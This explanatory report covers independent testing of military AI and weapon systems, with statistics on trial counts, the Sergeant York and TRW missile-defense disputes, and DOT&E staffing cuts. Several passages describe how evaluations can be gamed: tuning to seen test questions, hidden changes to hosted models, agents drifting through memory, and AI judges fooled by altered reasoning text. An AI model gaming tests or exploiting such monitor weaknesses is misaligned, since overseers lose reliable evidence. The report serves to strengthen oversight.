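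The government also asked for its own sets of test questions and a way to stop suppliers from gaming them. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) adds that the tool should measure whether people and AI do better together than either does alone.

A tool like this could give testers much of what the table lists, because they would run the environment themselves, keep the raw outputs and hold the test data. If the harness tests each model as it comes out, they could also compare suppliers on the same questions. But it would not show what a model was trained on, and a supplier could still change a hosted model after the test.

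Whoever builds the harness will have some influence over how it scores answers. If an AI developer or a firm it partly owns builds it, the conflict of interest in Scale AI's 2024 testing contract would recur. The Pentagon could avoid this by excluding firms whose models the harness will test and by owning the scoring code.

### Control of a hosted model

Testers who can only reach a model through the supplier's computers might look for hidden changes by testing it again. They would need new questions, since the supplier could have seen the old ones. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of 500 questions correctly in spring. On 500 new questions of the same difficulty in the fall, an unchanged model's score could easily differ by chance by up to

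1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.037

or nearly four percentage points. A model whose true accuracy had slipped to 88 percent would probably go unnoticed. With a copy of the model's files, testers could instead compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the files changes, and compare it with the earlier one in moments.

The Pentagon raised its own concern about supplier control in a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

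In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood. Both decisions can be correct because the courts applied different laws, but together they leave suppliers unsure how far they can press for limits.

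Before either ruling, the President had made the Pentagon's concern a general policy. He signed a memorandum on AI in national security on June 5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that these policies will become contract requirements.

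Much of this would help evaluators. A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers can switch it off, so strict enforcement would push agencies toward running models on computers they control. That would bring testers closer to having a fixed copy. Agencies may also grant exceptions of up to a year from the rule on ending contracts, including for test and evaluation, so testers could keep studying a model whose supplier was out of favor. The memorandum also calls for standard methods for testing AI in national security and, if Congress funds it, an AI test range.

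But the memorandum does not define a material change, and xAI's new instructions to Grok might have looked minor to the person who wrote them. It also does not require agencies to tell testers when they approve a change, so a program office could approve an update while the test office still relied on results from the earlier version. It tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", which will put pressure on whoever reviews the changes.

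Suppliers may instead learn from the dispute to keep quiet about their models' limits. That would cut testers off from much of what the suppliers' engineers know about the models' weak points. A warning about reliability differs in principle from a demand to control how the customer uses the product, but the two overlap in practice. A firm that says its model is too unreliable to choose targets is both giving a technical warning and objecting to a military use. If its managers fear that the Pentagon will hear only the objection, they may leave out the warning.

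There is no public evidence yet that suppliers have become more guarded, and they also have reason to speak up, since they don't want to be blamed for a failure they could have predicted. The government also has a serious argument that a military that depends on a model in wartime can't let a private firm decide which lawful missions it supports, and that an elected government is accountable for those choices in a way that a supplier is not. But the government can insist on deciding how to use a system without discouraging the supplier from explaining where it fails.

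### Terms to insist on

An evaluator has the most leverage before the government chooses a supplier. Someone from the test office should therefore help write the contract, and for an AI system should insist on terms like these:

- The supplier delivers a fixed copy of the version that troops will use. If it won't release the weights, it freezes that version on computers that the government or an approved cloud company controls, and keeps it available for later checks.
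- The supplier gives the test office notice of every change before making it, including changes to standing instructions and safety filters. Which changes call for a new test is a matter for the fielding decision.
- Testers collect the complete outputs and logs themselves, in a form they can read without the supplier's software.
- The supplier describes where and when it gathered its training data, and lets testers check whether their own examples are among them.
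- The supplier may not keep the government's test data or train on them.
- Testers may share results with DOT&E, the service test agencies and any other government office considering the product.
- The supplier tells testers about known weaknesses, and the government may not treat such a warning as a breach of contract or a sign of disloyalty.
- If the two sides disagree about rights or payment, the supplier provides access first and argues about it afterwards.

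The last of these could have let the F-35 program's testers work with the nine algorithms in 2019 while lawyers settled who owned them.

Suppliers have good reasons to resist giving evaluators some of this access. A developer may spend enormous sums training a model, and anyone who steals the weights gets most of the benefit for almost nothing, so every extra copy has to be guarded. A tester who has studied a supplier's training methods might later work for its rival. Even a large set of the model's answers has commercial value, because a competitor can train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. NSPM-11 directs government agencies to help companies protect their most advanced AI, including from malicious distillation.

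Lockheed made a similar argument in the simulator dispute. A firm that pays for its own research expects to control the results, and if the government claims them, firms may stop investing or stop selling to it. GAO notes that companies new to government work often worry about intellectual property. If an army demands the weights of every model, the best developers may decline to bid.

Most of these concerns are about who ends up owning or copying the material, but testers do not need to own it or take it away. They could examine weights and training records in a secure room, on the supplier's premises if necessary, and leave with only their notes and results. They could sign nondisclosure agreements, and the contract could bar them from working on a rival's similar product for a period. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it worked with commercial cloud companies to make its models available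 under the Pentagon's rules for sensitive information, so a developer can keep its weights and still provide a model outside its own offices.

A small supplier may struggle to pay for a secure room or spare the engineers to staff it. The government could include these costs in what it pays for the test. The security argument for limiting access is strongest for the model's weights and weaker for logs of the government's own tests. It hardly applies to notice of an update, since a supplier can announce one without revealing how it works.

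## Running the test and scoring the results

Testers can have a fixed copy of a system, its complete logs and test data the supplier has never seen, and still get a misleading result. The result also depends on the test conditions, who operates the system, which trials count and how the scores are combined. A supplier or program office that wants a pass can usually find a respectable reason for the choices that suit it.

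### How a test can flatter a system

Testers sensibly start with easy scenarios, because software that can't find a truck in an empty desert isn't ready for a town. Problems arise when testers never move on to harder scenarios, or when the report includes the desert score but not the conditions behind it.

Expert operators can also make a system look better than it would in ordinary use. In a trial of the drone software, one of the supplier's engineers might notice the light fading and adjust the software's alarm threshold. With a language model, she might reword a question until she gets a good answer. An analyst at the end of a night shift would probably do neither. American law keeps supplier staff out of the initial operational tests of major weapon programs, but in many other tests they may run the equipment, repair it or do the "data reduction" (turning raw recordings into usable results).

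Suppliers can also fit a system to a test they have seen. Suppose a supplier tries 20 versions of a model on the same 500 questions, and every version would answer 90 percent of all such questions correctly. Chance moves each score by a point or so, and if the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will typically score about 92.5 percent. The supplier submits that version in good faith, but it would probably score about 90 percent on 500 new questions. The government can prevent this by keeping its questions sealed and replacing any set that suppliers have seen.

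An overall score can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose the vehicle detector finds 873 of 900 vehicles in clear weather and 40 of 100 in snow. Its total of 913 out of 1,000 meets a 90% pass mark, but a unit working in snow would miss most of the vehicles it was looking for.

One remedy is to set a separate pass mark for each important condition. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends something close to this. It proposes that the Pentagon take over the lead from suppliers in developing AI benchmarks, and build them around particular regions and missions, with measures such as how far performance drops under stress. Each condition needs its own trials, though, so the total number of trials grows quickly.

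### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system is required to work 95 percent of the time. Ten successes in ten trials are not enough to show that it does, because a system that works only 80 percent of the time would also succeed in all ten about once in nine attempts. Testers therefore state a confidence level along with the reliability. To claim 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence, they need a test that a less reliable system would have at most a 10 percent chance of passing.

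The number of trials follows from one multiplication. If a system works with probability *R* in each trial, and the trials do not affect one another, the chance that it works in all of *n* trials is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. For a confidence level *C*, that chance must be no more than 1 − *C*:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The inequality changes direction because the logarithm of *R*, a number below 1, is negative. With *R* at 0.95 and *C* at 0.90, the answer is 44.9, so testers need 45 trials without a failure. With *R* at 0.99 and the same *C*, the answer is 229.1, so testers need 230.

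If the system fails once, the test needs 77 trials instead of 45, because testers must also allow for the chance that a weaker system would fail exactly once. Higher standards also require more trials. The software in the base-rate example had to correctly reject about 99.95 percent of non-targets, and showing that with the same confidence would take 4,605 non-targets in a row without a false alarm.

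The formula also assumes that every trial gives the system the same chance of success. Testers learn much less from 45 clips of the same road, filmed on one flight in the same light, than from 45 clips from different flights. If they divide 45 trials equally among five kinds of terrain, they have nine for each, and nine successes in nine trials support a claim of only 77 percent reliability on that terrain. And if the supplier updates the software after the thirtieth trial, the first 30 trials, strictly speaking, tested a different product.

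### Trials that don't count

Testers sometimes declare a trial a "no test" because something outside the system spoiled it, such as a target drone crashing on takeoff or a thunderstorm closing the range. Counting such a trial against the system would be unfair, but the same label can also remove failures that were the system's fault.

Suppose a system fails 5 of 50 trials, scoring 90 percent against a pass mark of 95. The supplier argues that four of the failures had outside causes, such as a bad cable or a badly briefed crew. If the testers agree and exclude those trials, the score rises to 98 percent, because the same 45 successes are now counted out of 46 trials.

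| | Trials | Failures | Score | Reliability shown with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 50 | 5 | 90% | 82% |
| After four exclusions | 46 | 1 | 98% | 92% |

The last column shows that the exclusions would not have been enough if the pass mark had included a confidence level, because even one failure in 46 trials does not demonstrate 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. A pass mark that is only a percentage does not protect against such exclusions.

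An evaluator can also check whether chance could explain the exclusions. If outside faults occurred at random and didn't affect the outcome, the probability that all four excluded trials would be failures is about 1 in 46,000. So either the faults caused the failures, which is possible, or someone looked for faults only in the trials that failed. The evaluator can find out which by searching the successful trials for the same faults. In the earlier snow footage example, this would mean checking whether the supposedly faulty camera also filmed clips in which the software found every vehicle. If those clips were scored, the excluded ones should have been too.

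The test agency should write the rules for excluding trials into the test plan before the first trial, and apply them to successes as well as failures. During the test, someone who has not seen the outcome should decide whether a trial was valid, using only the record of the conditions. The supplier and the program office can provide evidence, such as a maintenance log, but should not take part in the decision. The American ban on suppliers helping to set the criteria for operational tests supports this approach, since a rule about which trials count is in effect part of the criteria.

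An agency that refused every late exclusion would sometimes fail a good system. It can exclude a trial for a reason the test plan didn't foresee if it repeats the trial under the same conditions and reports the score with and without the excluded trial. It should be wary of blaming the crew, because operational testing is partly meant to show whether ordinary troops can use the system. If several crews make the same mistake, the fault probably lies in the design or the training.

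### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an armored gun meant to protect the US Army's front-line forces from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had twin 40-millimeter guns, a radar to find targets and a computer to control the firing. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes a plan to buy 614 of them quickly, for about $4 billion. The Army let two competing firms design their prototypes with little supervision, chose Ford Aerospace in 1981, and put off much of the testing until after production had begun.

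Ford took part in several of the early tests of the Sergeant York gun. In 1982 the Army's testers abandoned a long reliability test because they judged the prototype unfit for it. Pentagon officials said that constant testing had nearly worn out some of its parts and that it lacked features of the production model. The project manager and Ford then jointly directed some reliability tests. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) called this a departure from normal procedure.

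The early tests were also limited. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles in a durability and reliability test. Testers fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. The summary sent to Congress mentioned only that there had been fewer events than planned.

In the summer of 1984 the defense secretary ordered an extra test in conditions as close to operational as possible. It lasted five days and used three guns. The Army's operational test agency planned and assessed it, while Ford handled maintenance, repairs and data reduction. Connor reported that the crews worked well and hit moving targets, but that the gun had trouble keeping up with tanks and performed worse against electronic jamming at longer distances. GAO later called the results inconclusive because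 the conditions were not realistic enough and there were too few trials.

The main tests took place in 1985. The first compared production guns with the contract's specifications, and the gun met or exceeded 141 (87 percent) of the 163 that the Army tested. Ford's warranty covered these specifications, measured under controlled conditions, but not the gun's performance in realistic combat. Some of the failures were serious. The system that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between breakdowns instead of the specified 260.

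The second was an operational test that ran from April to June. Forces defended by the Sergeant York fought simulated battles, as did forces defended by the Vulcan, the gun it was meant to replace. The Sergeant York would count as effective if aircraft destroyed 27 to 36 percent less of the defended force than they did when the Vulcan defended it. The Army got 51 valid half-hour trials, and its own evaluators worried that these were too few.

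Four groups then judged the results:

- The Army center that made the first evaluation doubted that such varied trials could be compared. It gave more weight to the more than 1,200 occasions on which the Sergeant York could have engaged an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective.
- The Army's operational test agency used the trials, but dropped some in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat to the defended force. It concluded that the gun met the pass mark, while acknowledging that the pass mark had limitations. It also found that the gun was available for use at most 64 percent of the time, or an estimated 33 percent counting waits for spare parts and paperwork, when the Army required 90 percent.
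- The office of the Army's civilian secretary, which gave the official Army position, found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan. It did not mention the limitations of the pass mark.
- DOT&E, which Congress had created less than two years earlier, reviewed the same data. It agreed that the gun was an improvement on the Vulcan, but found that it did not adequately protect the force and broke down too often.

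Time quoted DOT&E's director, Jack Krings, as saying the gun "was not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces". Helicopters had fired while hovering beyond its range. On August 27, 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the program after Ford had delivered 64 guns. He said the gun offered only marginal improvements and that ending the program would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985).

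The Army had a case for dropping those trials, since a gun can hardly protect anyone from an aircraft that isn't attacking. But the agency decided this after the test, and dropping the trials shrank a sample that Army evaluators already thought too small. The center preferred to use the 1,200 engagement opportunities, but these are not 1,200 separate trials, because opportunities within one battle share a crew, a landscape and a broken radar. The Pentagon told GAO that the Army's evaluations were parts of a single process, and that the final one drew on additional and more valid results.

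DOT&E and the Army also disagreed about the standard. The Army asked whether the gun was better than the Vulcan, while DOT&E also asked whether it was good enough. Independence mattered because both questions were reasonable, and the answer to the Army's would have kept the program going.

### TRW's missile-defense software

The Sergeant York dispute was about what the Army's data meant. Twelve years later, a dispute over missile defense was about whether anyone outside the firms had examined all the data on an early classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories as the vehicle detector does.

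The Pentagon wanted a small craft, called a kill vehicle, that would destroy an enemy warhead by hitting it in space. A missile can release decoys along with its warhead, so the craft had to pick out the warhead. Boeing was developing one design, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software. The software measured features of each object's infrared signal, compared them with reference data on how a warhead and each decoy should look, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

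In June 1997 a rocket carried Boeing's sensor into space to watch a mock warhead and several decoys. Program officials described the flight as an early experiment and had not planned to test the software. They decided to test it immediately before the flight, when the tools for the analysis did not yet exist, so nobody had set rules in advance about which data would count. The sensor also did not cool to the intended temperature, and it reported objects that were not there more than 200 times as often as Boeing's requirement allowed.

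Boeing processed the recordings and tracked the objects by hand, and TRW ran its software on the result. In August 1997 the firms reported that the software had correctly picked out the mock warhead. They called the flight a success and the sensor's performance excellent. In an April 1998 addendum, they disclosed that TRW had used only about a third of the signals and had cut the reference data to match.

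Most of the missing signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating. TRW said that gaps in the data would have made its software drop the objects and start again. This explanation is plausible. The last few seconds are harder to explain, and here the accounts conflict:

- Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, alleged that TRW left them out because the software had begun to choose a decoy.
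- Outside reviewers said that TRW stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view. GAO found that the missing data began several seconds before that.
- Boeing said that the images had blurred as the sensor flew past. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the unblurred data.

The April 1998 addendum covered a few of the missing seconds. During those seconds, one decoy rose in the ranking, but the mock warhead still ranked first. In *Missile Defense* (2002), GAO could not determine whether a decoy would have overtaken it in the remaining seconds.

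Schwartz had joined TRW in September 1995 and worked on a planned addition to the software. In February 1996 she told the firm that her tests showed the addition did not work, and demanded that it tell the Pentagon and Boeing's predecessor on the project. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, and she later added allegations about the flight test. TRW denied improperly manipulating the data.

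Two outside groups looked into her claims. Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the project office oversee the kill vehicle, ran the software in 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45. But the attacks were simple, and Nichols gave the software perfect information about how the warhead and decoys would look. This was a fair test of what the contract asked for, since the Pentagon expected hostile countries to use only simple decoys before 2010, but it didn't cover the harder set of objects flown in 1997. Nichols had also planned to use the flight data, which its engineers thought would take two weeks once they had everything they needed, but they didn't do it, citing limited resources.

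A Pentagon investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the program office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing advisory group. Five scientists from three federally funded research centers wrote their own versions of the software's main functions and got essentially the same results as TRW. They thought the software was well designed but would probably fail if the reference data did not closely match what the sensor detected. However, they used the same third of the signals, which Boeing and TRW had already processed, and 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. One member said this was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the firms of tampering with the raw data. In March 1999 the Department of Justice, relying mainly on these two reviews, decided not to join her lawsuit.

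GAO concluded that neither review had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim. It did not rerun the analysis because it lacked the engineers and computers. It found that the firms' reports, taken together, had let the project office understand the main results and limitations, though words like "excellent" invited misunderstanding. Officials from the project office and Nichols said the firms had told them orally about all the problems in late August 1997, but neither the project office nor the firms could produce a record of it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, GAO found no fraud, and the Pentagon and its contractors called the report irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design.

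Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made broader charges. He wrote to the White House in 2000 that the firms and the program office had tampered with the data and the analysis, and that the outside team's work was faulty. He also alleged that officials had cut the number of decoys in later tests to hide the sensor's weakness. In GAO's companion *Missile Defense* report (2002), officials explain that an independent panel had advised them that hitting a warhead in space was hard enough without decoys in the first attempts, and that after much debate the program manager kept one large balloon. An MIT web page on Postol's research group still describes the 1997 results as falsified and GAO's reports as confirming his suspicions, which goes further than GAO did.

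Two of the five outside reviewers worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They were accused of research misconduct, and the dispute lasted until 2007, when a Pentagon investigation found the charges unsubstantiated, according to MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges*.

The evidence shows that firms with a stake in the result chose after the flight which data to analyze, and that no independent evaluator checked that choice by running the software on the full recording. It does not show that TRW faked its result, and the extra seconds in the 1998 addendum count in the company's favor. One flight would have proved little about reliability anyway, because by the formula above a single success shows with 90 percent confidence only that a system works at least 10 percent of the time.

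Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the review team's members were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical, and that a panel on a contested question should include critics as well as supporters. The program official who commissioned the review replied that he wanted people who already knew the subject and could finish quickly. He had expected the work to take one or two months, but it took about eight.

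### Testing AI agents

Unlike the TRW software, which had one mock warhead to find, AI agents often carry out tasks that have no single correct answer. The table lists the eight assumptions that Richard and colleagues found behind established testing methods, and how agents weaken each.

| What established methods assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behavior into classes and sample each one | The agent makes up its actions as it goes, so similar tasks can lead to very different actions |
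| Testers know in advance what inputs the system will get | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The system connects to a fixed set of tools and platforms | It may gain tools or helper agents after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small variations grow |
| Test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behavior without any declared change |
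| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Results for the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send one another free-form text, and errors spread between them |
| A person can understand the system and step in | The agent may act too fast, or too often, for anyone to follow |

In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships, submarines and aircraft around a naval task group. It merges reports from radar, sonar and allied networks, and asks particular platforms for more when it finds a gap. When one watch of officers hands over to the next, the agent carries over both the picture and its own earlier inferences, without marking the inferences as different from observations. After some weeks at sea, it may behave quite differently from the agent that passed the test. Nobody has updated the software, so no rule requires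 a new test. The digital fingerprint described earlier would also still match, unless it covered the agent's memory.

An agent's memory also reduces the effective number of trials. Suppose testers run nine sessions of five trials each with an agent that remembers earlier trials in the same session. If results within a session have a correlation of 0.5, a standard rough correction divides the 45 trials by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. If all 45 trials succeed, they count as about 15 independent successes and support a claim of about 86 percent reliability rather than 95 percent.

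Richard and colleagues do not conclude that testing agents is pointless. They argue that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control", but that they could support narrower claims as the methods mature. For the naval agent, these might be:

- The agent is fit for a stated job under stated conditions, such as advising one task group, with no authority to give orders.
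- It reaches its answers by acceptable steps. Testers would check the log to see whether it consulted the sonar before reporting an area clear, because a lucky guess can produce a correct picture.
- Separate software enforces certain limits, for example by blocking any instruction to switch off a radar until an officer approves.
- Its results vary from run to run by no more than a stated amount. Testers measure this by repeating the same scenario with the same starting memory.

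The third claim is probably the easiest to test, because the blocking software can be simple and predictable even if the agent is not. Some of the evidence for the other claims must be gathered after fielding. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the version that passed, run it on samples of live data, and see how far the fielded agent has drifted from it. The fixed copy that a contract should secure could also be used for this.

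The evidence for these difficulties is still mostly indirect. Richard and colleagues inferred them from published descriptions of testing methods and agents, without running tests. The documents they used came mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and classified programs may have solved some of these problems. They did not address how to test whether a person can supervise an agent, leaving that for later work.

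### Why weak methods need independent judges

Judging an agent depends much more on opinion than counting the trucks that a detector found. Suppose the naval agent stops consulting one ship's radar. It may have correctly decided that the radar was unreliable, or it may have drawn a bad inference weeks ago and kept it. An evaluator has to decide which happened, which runs are typical, and whether a roundabout series of steps was acceptable. The supplier benefits from lenient answers, and even if each one is honest, together they could produce a pass.

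When another AI model judges the results, whoever picks that model and writes its instructions can still influence the score, so that person needs to be as independent as a human scorer. Richard and colleagues cite research in which a model's verdicts changed when the scoring instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of wrongly favorable verdicts by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to sorting through results than to certifying a system.

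A supplier could argue that its judgment is most valuable here because its engineers understand the agent best. Evaluators can use that knowledge before scoring by asking the engineers why the agent might drop a radar and what evidence in the log would show it, then writing down the rule they will apply.

Test agencies can also measure how much a verdict depends on judgment. Two teams can score the same logs without seeing each other's results and report how often they disagree. Because the Army's evaluators and DOT&E disagreed about the Sergeant York, Weinberger learned that the verdict depended on the standard and on which trials counted. But scoring everything twice takes more evaluators, and few people can judge an agent's reasoning.

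## Staffing and funding the government's test offices

A test office can use a second team of scorers only if it has the staff. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the civilian posts in DOT&E, its operational test office.

### Why Congress created DOT&E

Congress created the office in September 1983, after the Senate voted 91–5 for it. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, attribute the vote to scandals over badly tested weapons (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They name the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York gun.

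Lawmakers wanted the director to be able to report bad news directly to the Secretary of Defense. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, which reprints section 139 with its history, shows how the law has changed. The director originally reported directly to the Secretary, without review by anyone else. Congress deleted that provision in 1993. A year later it added the director's present right of direct access to the Secretary, though the section no longer names the Secretary as the director's immediate superior. The office also answers to Congress, which receives an annual report by January 31 and can demand information about any operational test.

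The director's right to information covers every Pentagon record that the director considers necessary, including the data behind simulations. The director can also send observers to any operational test and the preparations for it. But the director may not run developmental tests and can only advise the officials who do.

DOT&E can hold up only some purchases. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reports that the law requires DOT&E to approve test plans for programs that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI developers, at up to $200 million each, fall well below both thresholds. The director can also designate a cheaper program as a major one and oversee it, so oversight of a typical AI purchase depends on the director's choice and on having staff available.

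### The May 2025 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts on May 27, 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a two-page memo. He told the office to stop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work done elsewhere. His other orders concerned people:

- The office would keep 30 civilian posts, including no more than one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Everyone else would get a layoff notice within seven days.
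- All its senior executives would go on leave immediately.
- Civilians on the services' payrolls who worked at the office would return to their services.
- Contracting officers would end all support from contractors' staff within seven days. After 60 days the office could ask for some of it back, and the deputy secretary would review the request.

Hegseth also put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of the director's duties. Quade knew testing, but he came from one of the services whose tests the office reviews.

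Military Times (2026) reported that the office issued six layoff notices between June and October 2025, and that a stopgap spending law paused layoffs across the government in November. By then the office had regained some posts.

### Reconciling the figures

Published accounts of the cuts differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
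| Staff, civilian and military, as reported in May 2025 | 94 | 45 or 46 |
| Authorized civilian posts, including vacancies | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 by September 2025 |
| Civilian posts in GAO's table of units | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |

The figure of 94 appeared in the first news stories, including Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. The memo's 30 civilians and 15 military staff add up to 45, and Albon's total of 46 probably counts the one senior executive separately. The 126 comes from GAO's June 2026 review of the reorganization and includes empty posts. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 106 of them were filled at the time. The gap between 106 and 94 may reflect departures in the months before the memo, or different rules about who belonged to the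 office.

In the memo, the 45 staff Hegseth intended to keep include both civilian and military personnel, while the 45 posts in GAO's later figures are civilian posts alone, counted after the partial recovery. The office's authorized civilian posts had fallen 76 percent at their lowest point and were still down 64 percent in January 2026.

GAO also lists posts by unit, which total 89 in May 2025. The list probably leaves out some of the 126, because it has no row for the unit that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganization closed.

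The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had held between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024. Breaking Defense put the list at 173 in May 2025, before 90 removals, but GAO's yearly figures show that 173 is the total after the removals. Albon counted more than 250 programs in late May, so most of the drop came in the four months after the memo.

The timing suggests that the cuts contributed, but they cannot account for every removal. The reasons GAO heard included completed testing, programs that had been merged or cancelled, and DOT&E's view that oversight was no longer necessary. The last reason is worrying because an office with a third of its posts may decide that oversight is unnecessary when it actually lacks the staff to do it.

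Although the list of programs was shorter, the remaining staff each had more to do. GAO's table shows that the four units covering air, naval, land, and space and strategic warfare had 62 posts in May 2025, or roughly one for every four programs on the list. In January 2026 they had 28, or about one for every six. The land unit went from 19 posts to five, while the cyber unit lost only one of its 10.

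### What the smaller office lost

The clearest damage was to data access. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which had long supplied the office with analysts, also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When the Pentagon suspended IDA's contract, DOT&E's staff could not access the data for about two months, while some of them were trying to take over programs from colleagues who had just left. The director still had a legal right to every record, but it was of little use while IDA held the records and its contract was suspended. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data. AI makes the need greater, because the evidence about an AI agent consists largely of logs.

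The office also lost expertise. Action officers, who each follow particular programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their own fields, or both. They pointed to a gap in electronic warfare expertise. The closed unit for emerging technologies had the title that came closest to covering AI. An officer who has spent a career on armored vehicles can read the test plan for a language model, but may not think to ask whether the supplier has already seen the test questions.

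The office's standing with the services also fell. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals, and had carried knowledge over from one director or administration to the next. Action officers now do those jobs on top of their own, without authority to supervise staff. A two-star general who wants a weak test plan approved can more easily dismiss an objection from someone several grades below. The present director told GAO that he was trying to make these senior supervisory posts.

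Much of this evidence comes from interviews with the remaining staff, who are unlikely to call cuts to their own office harmless. But the loss of data, the smaller secure workspace for classified files and the number of posts do not depend on their opinions.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth argued that the office had grown beyond its legal purpose. He cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. He did not name the functions, but the charge of redundancy is easy to understand. Each service tests its own systems and writes its own evaluation. DOT&E then writes another, often from the same data, and a program manager may have to satisfy both sets of evaluators. GAO agreed that the reorganization had streamlined some of the office's processes.

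Speed was the larger aim. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was accepting a greater chance that a purchase would go wrong so that troops would not have to fight without new equipment. This can make sense for software, since engineers can often fix a fault within days of hearing about it. It makes less sense when the fault stays hidden, and the main job of testers is to find hidden faults.

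Hegseth also expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists a fiscal 2027 Pentagon request of about $1.07 trillion, so the saving is about 0.03 percent of the request. Even a share that small can be waste, so the percentage does not show that the office was worth its cost. It is more useful to compare the saving with the spending the office might prevent. Caspar Weinberger estimated that cancelling the Sergeant York saved $3 billion, which is about ten years of Hegseth's expected saving before inflation, though DOT&E was only one of Weinberger's sources of advice.

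The layoffs can also account for only a small part of the $300 million saving. Even at a generous $250,000 a year each, the 96 lost civilian posts would save $24 million, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the saving must therefore come from contracts and from test programs that the office paid for. Warren and Norcross wrote that the office's budget had fallen by almost 80 percent, and asked who had calculated the saving and from what analysis. Congress had also ordered a report on how the reorganization affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had still not delivered it in May 2026.

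### How former officials saw the risk

A former senior defense official told Defense One that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services have strong test organizations of their own. The official would worry more about lower testing standards, which the memo did not appear to introduce. Warren and Norcross cite a former Trump official who doubted that the office could do everything the law requires with "a couple of handfuls of people". Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the move "reckless and damaging".

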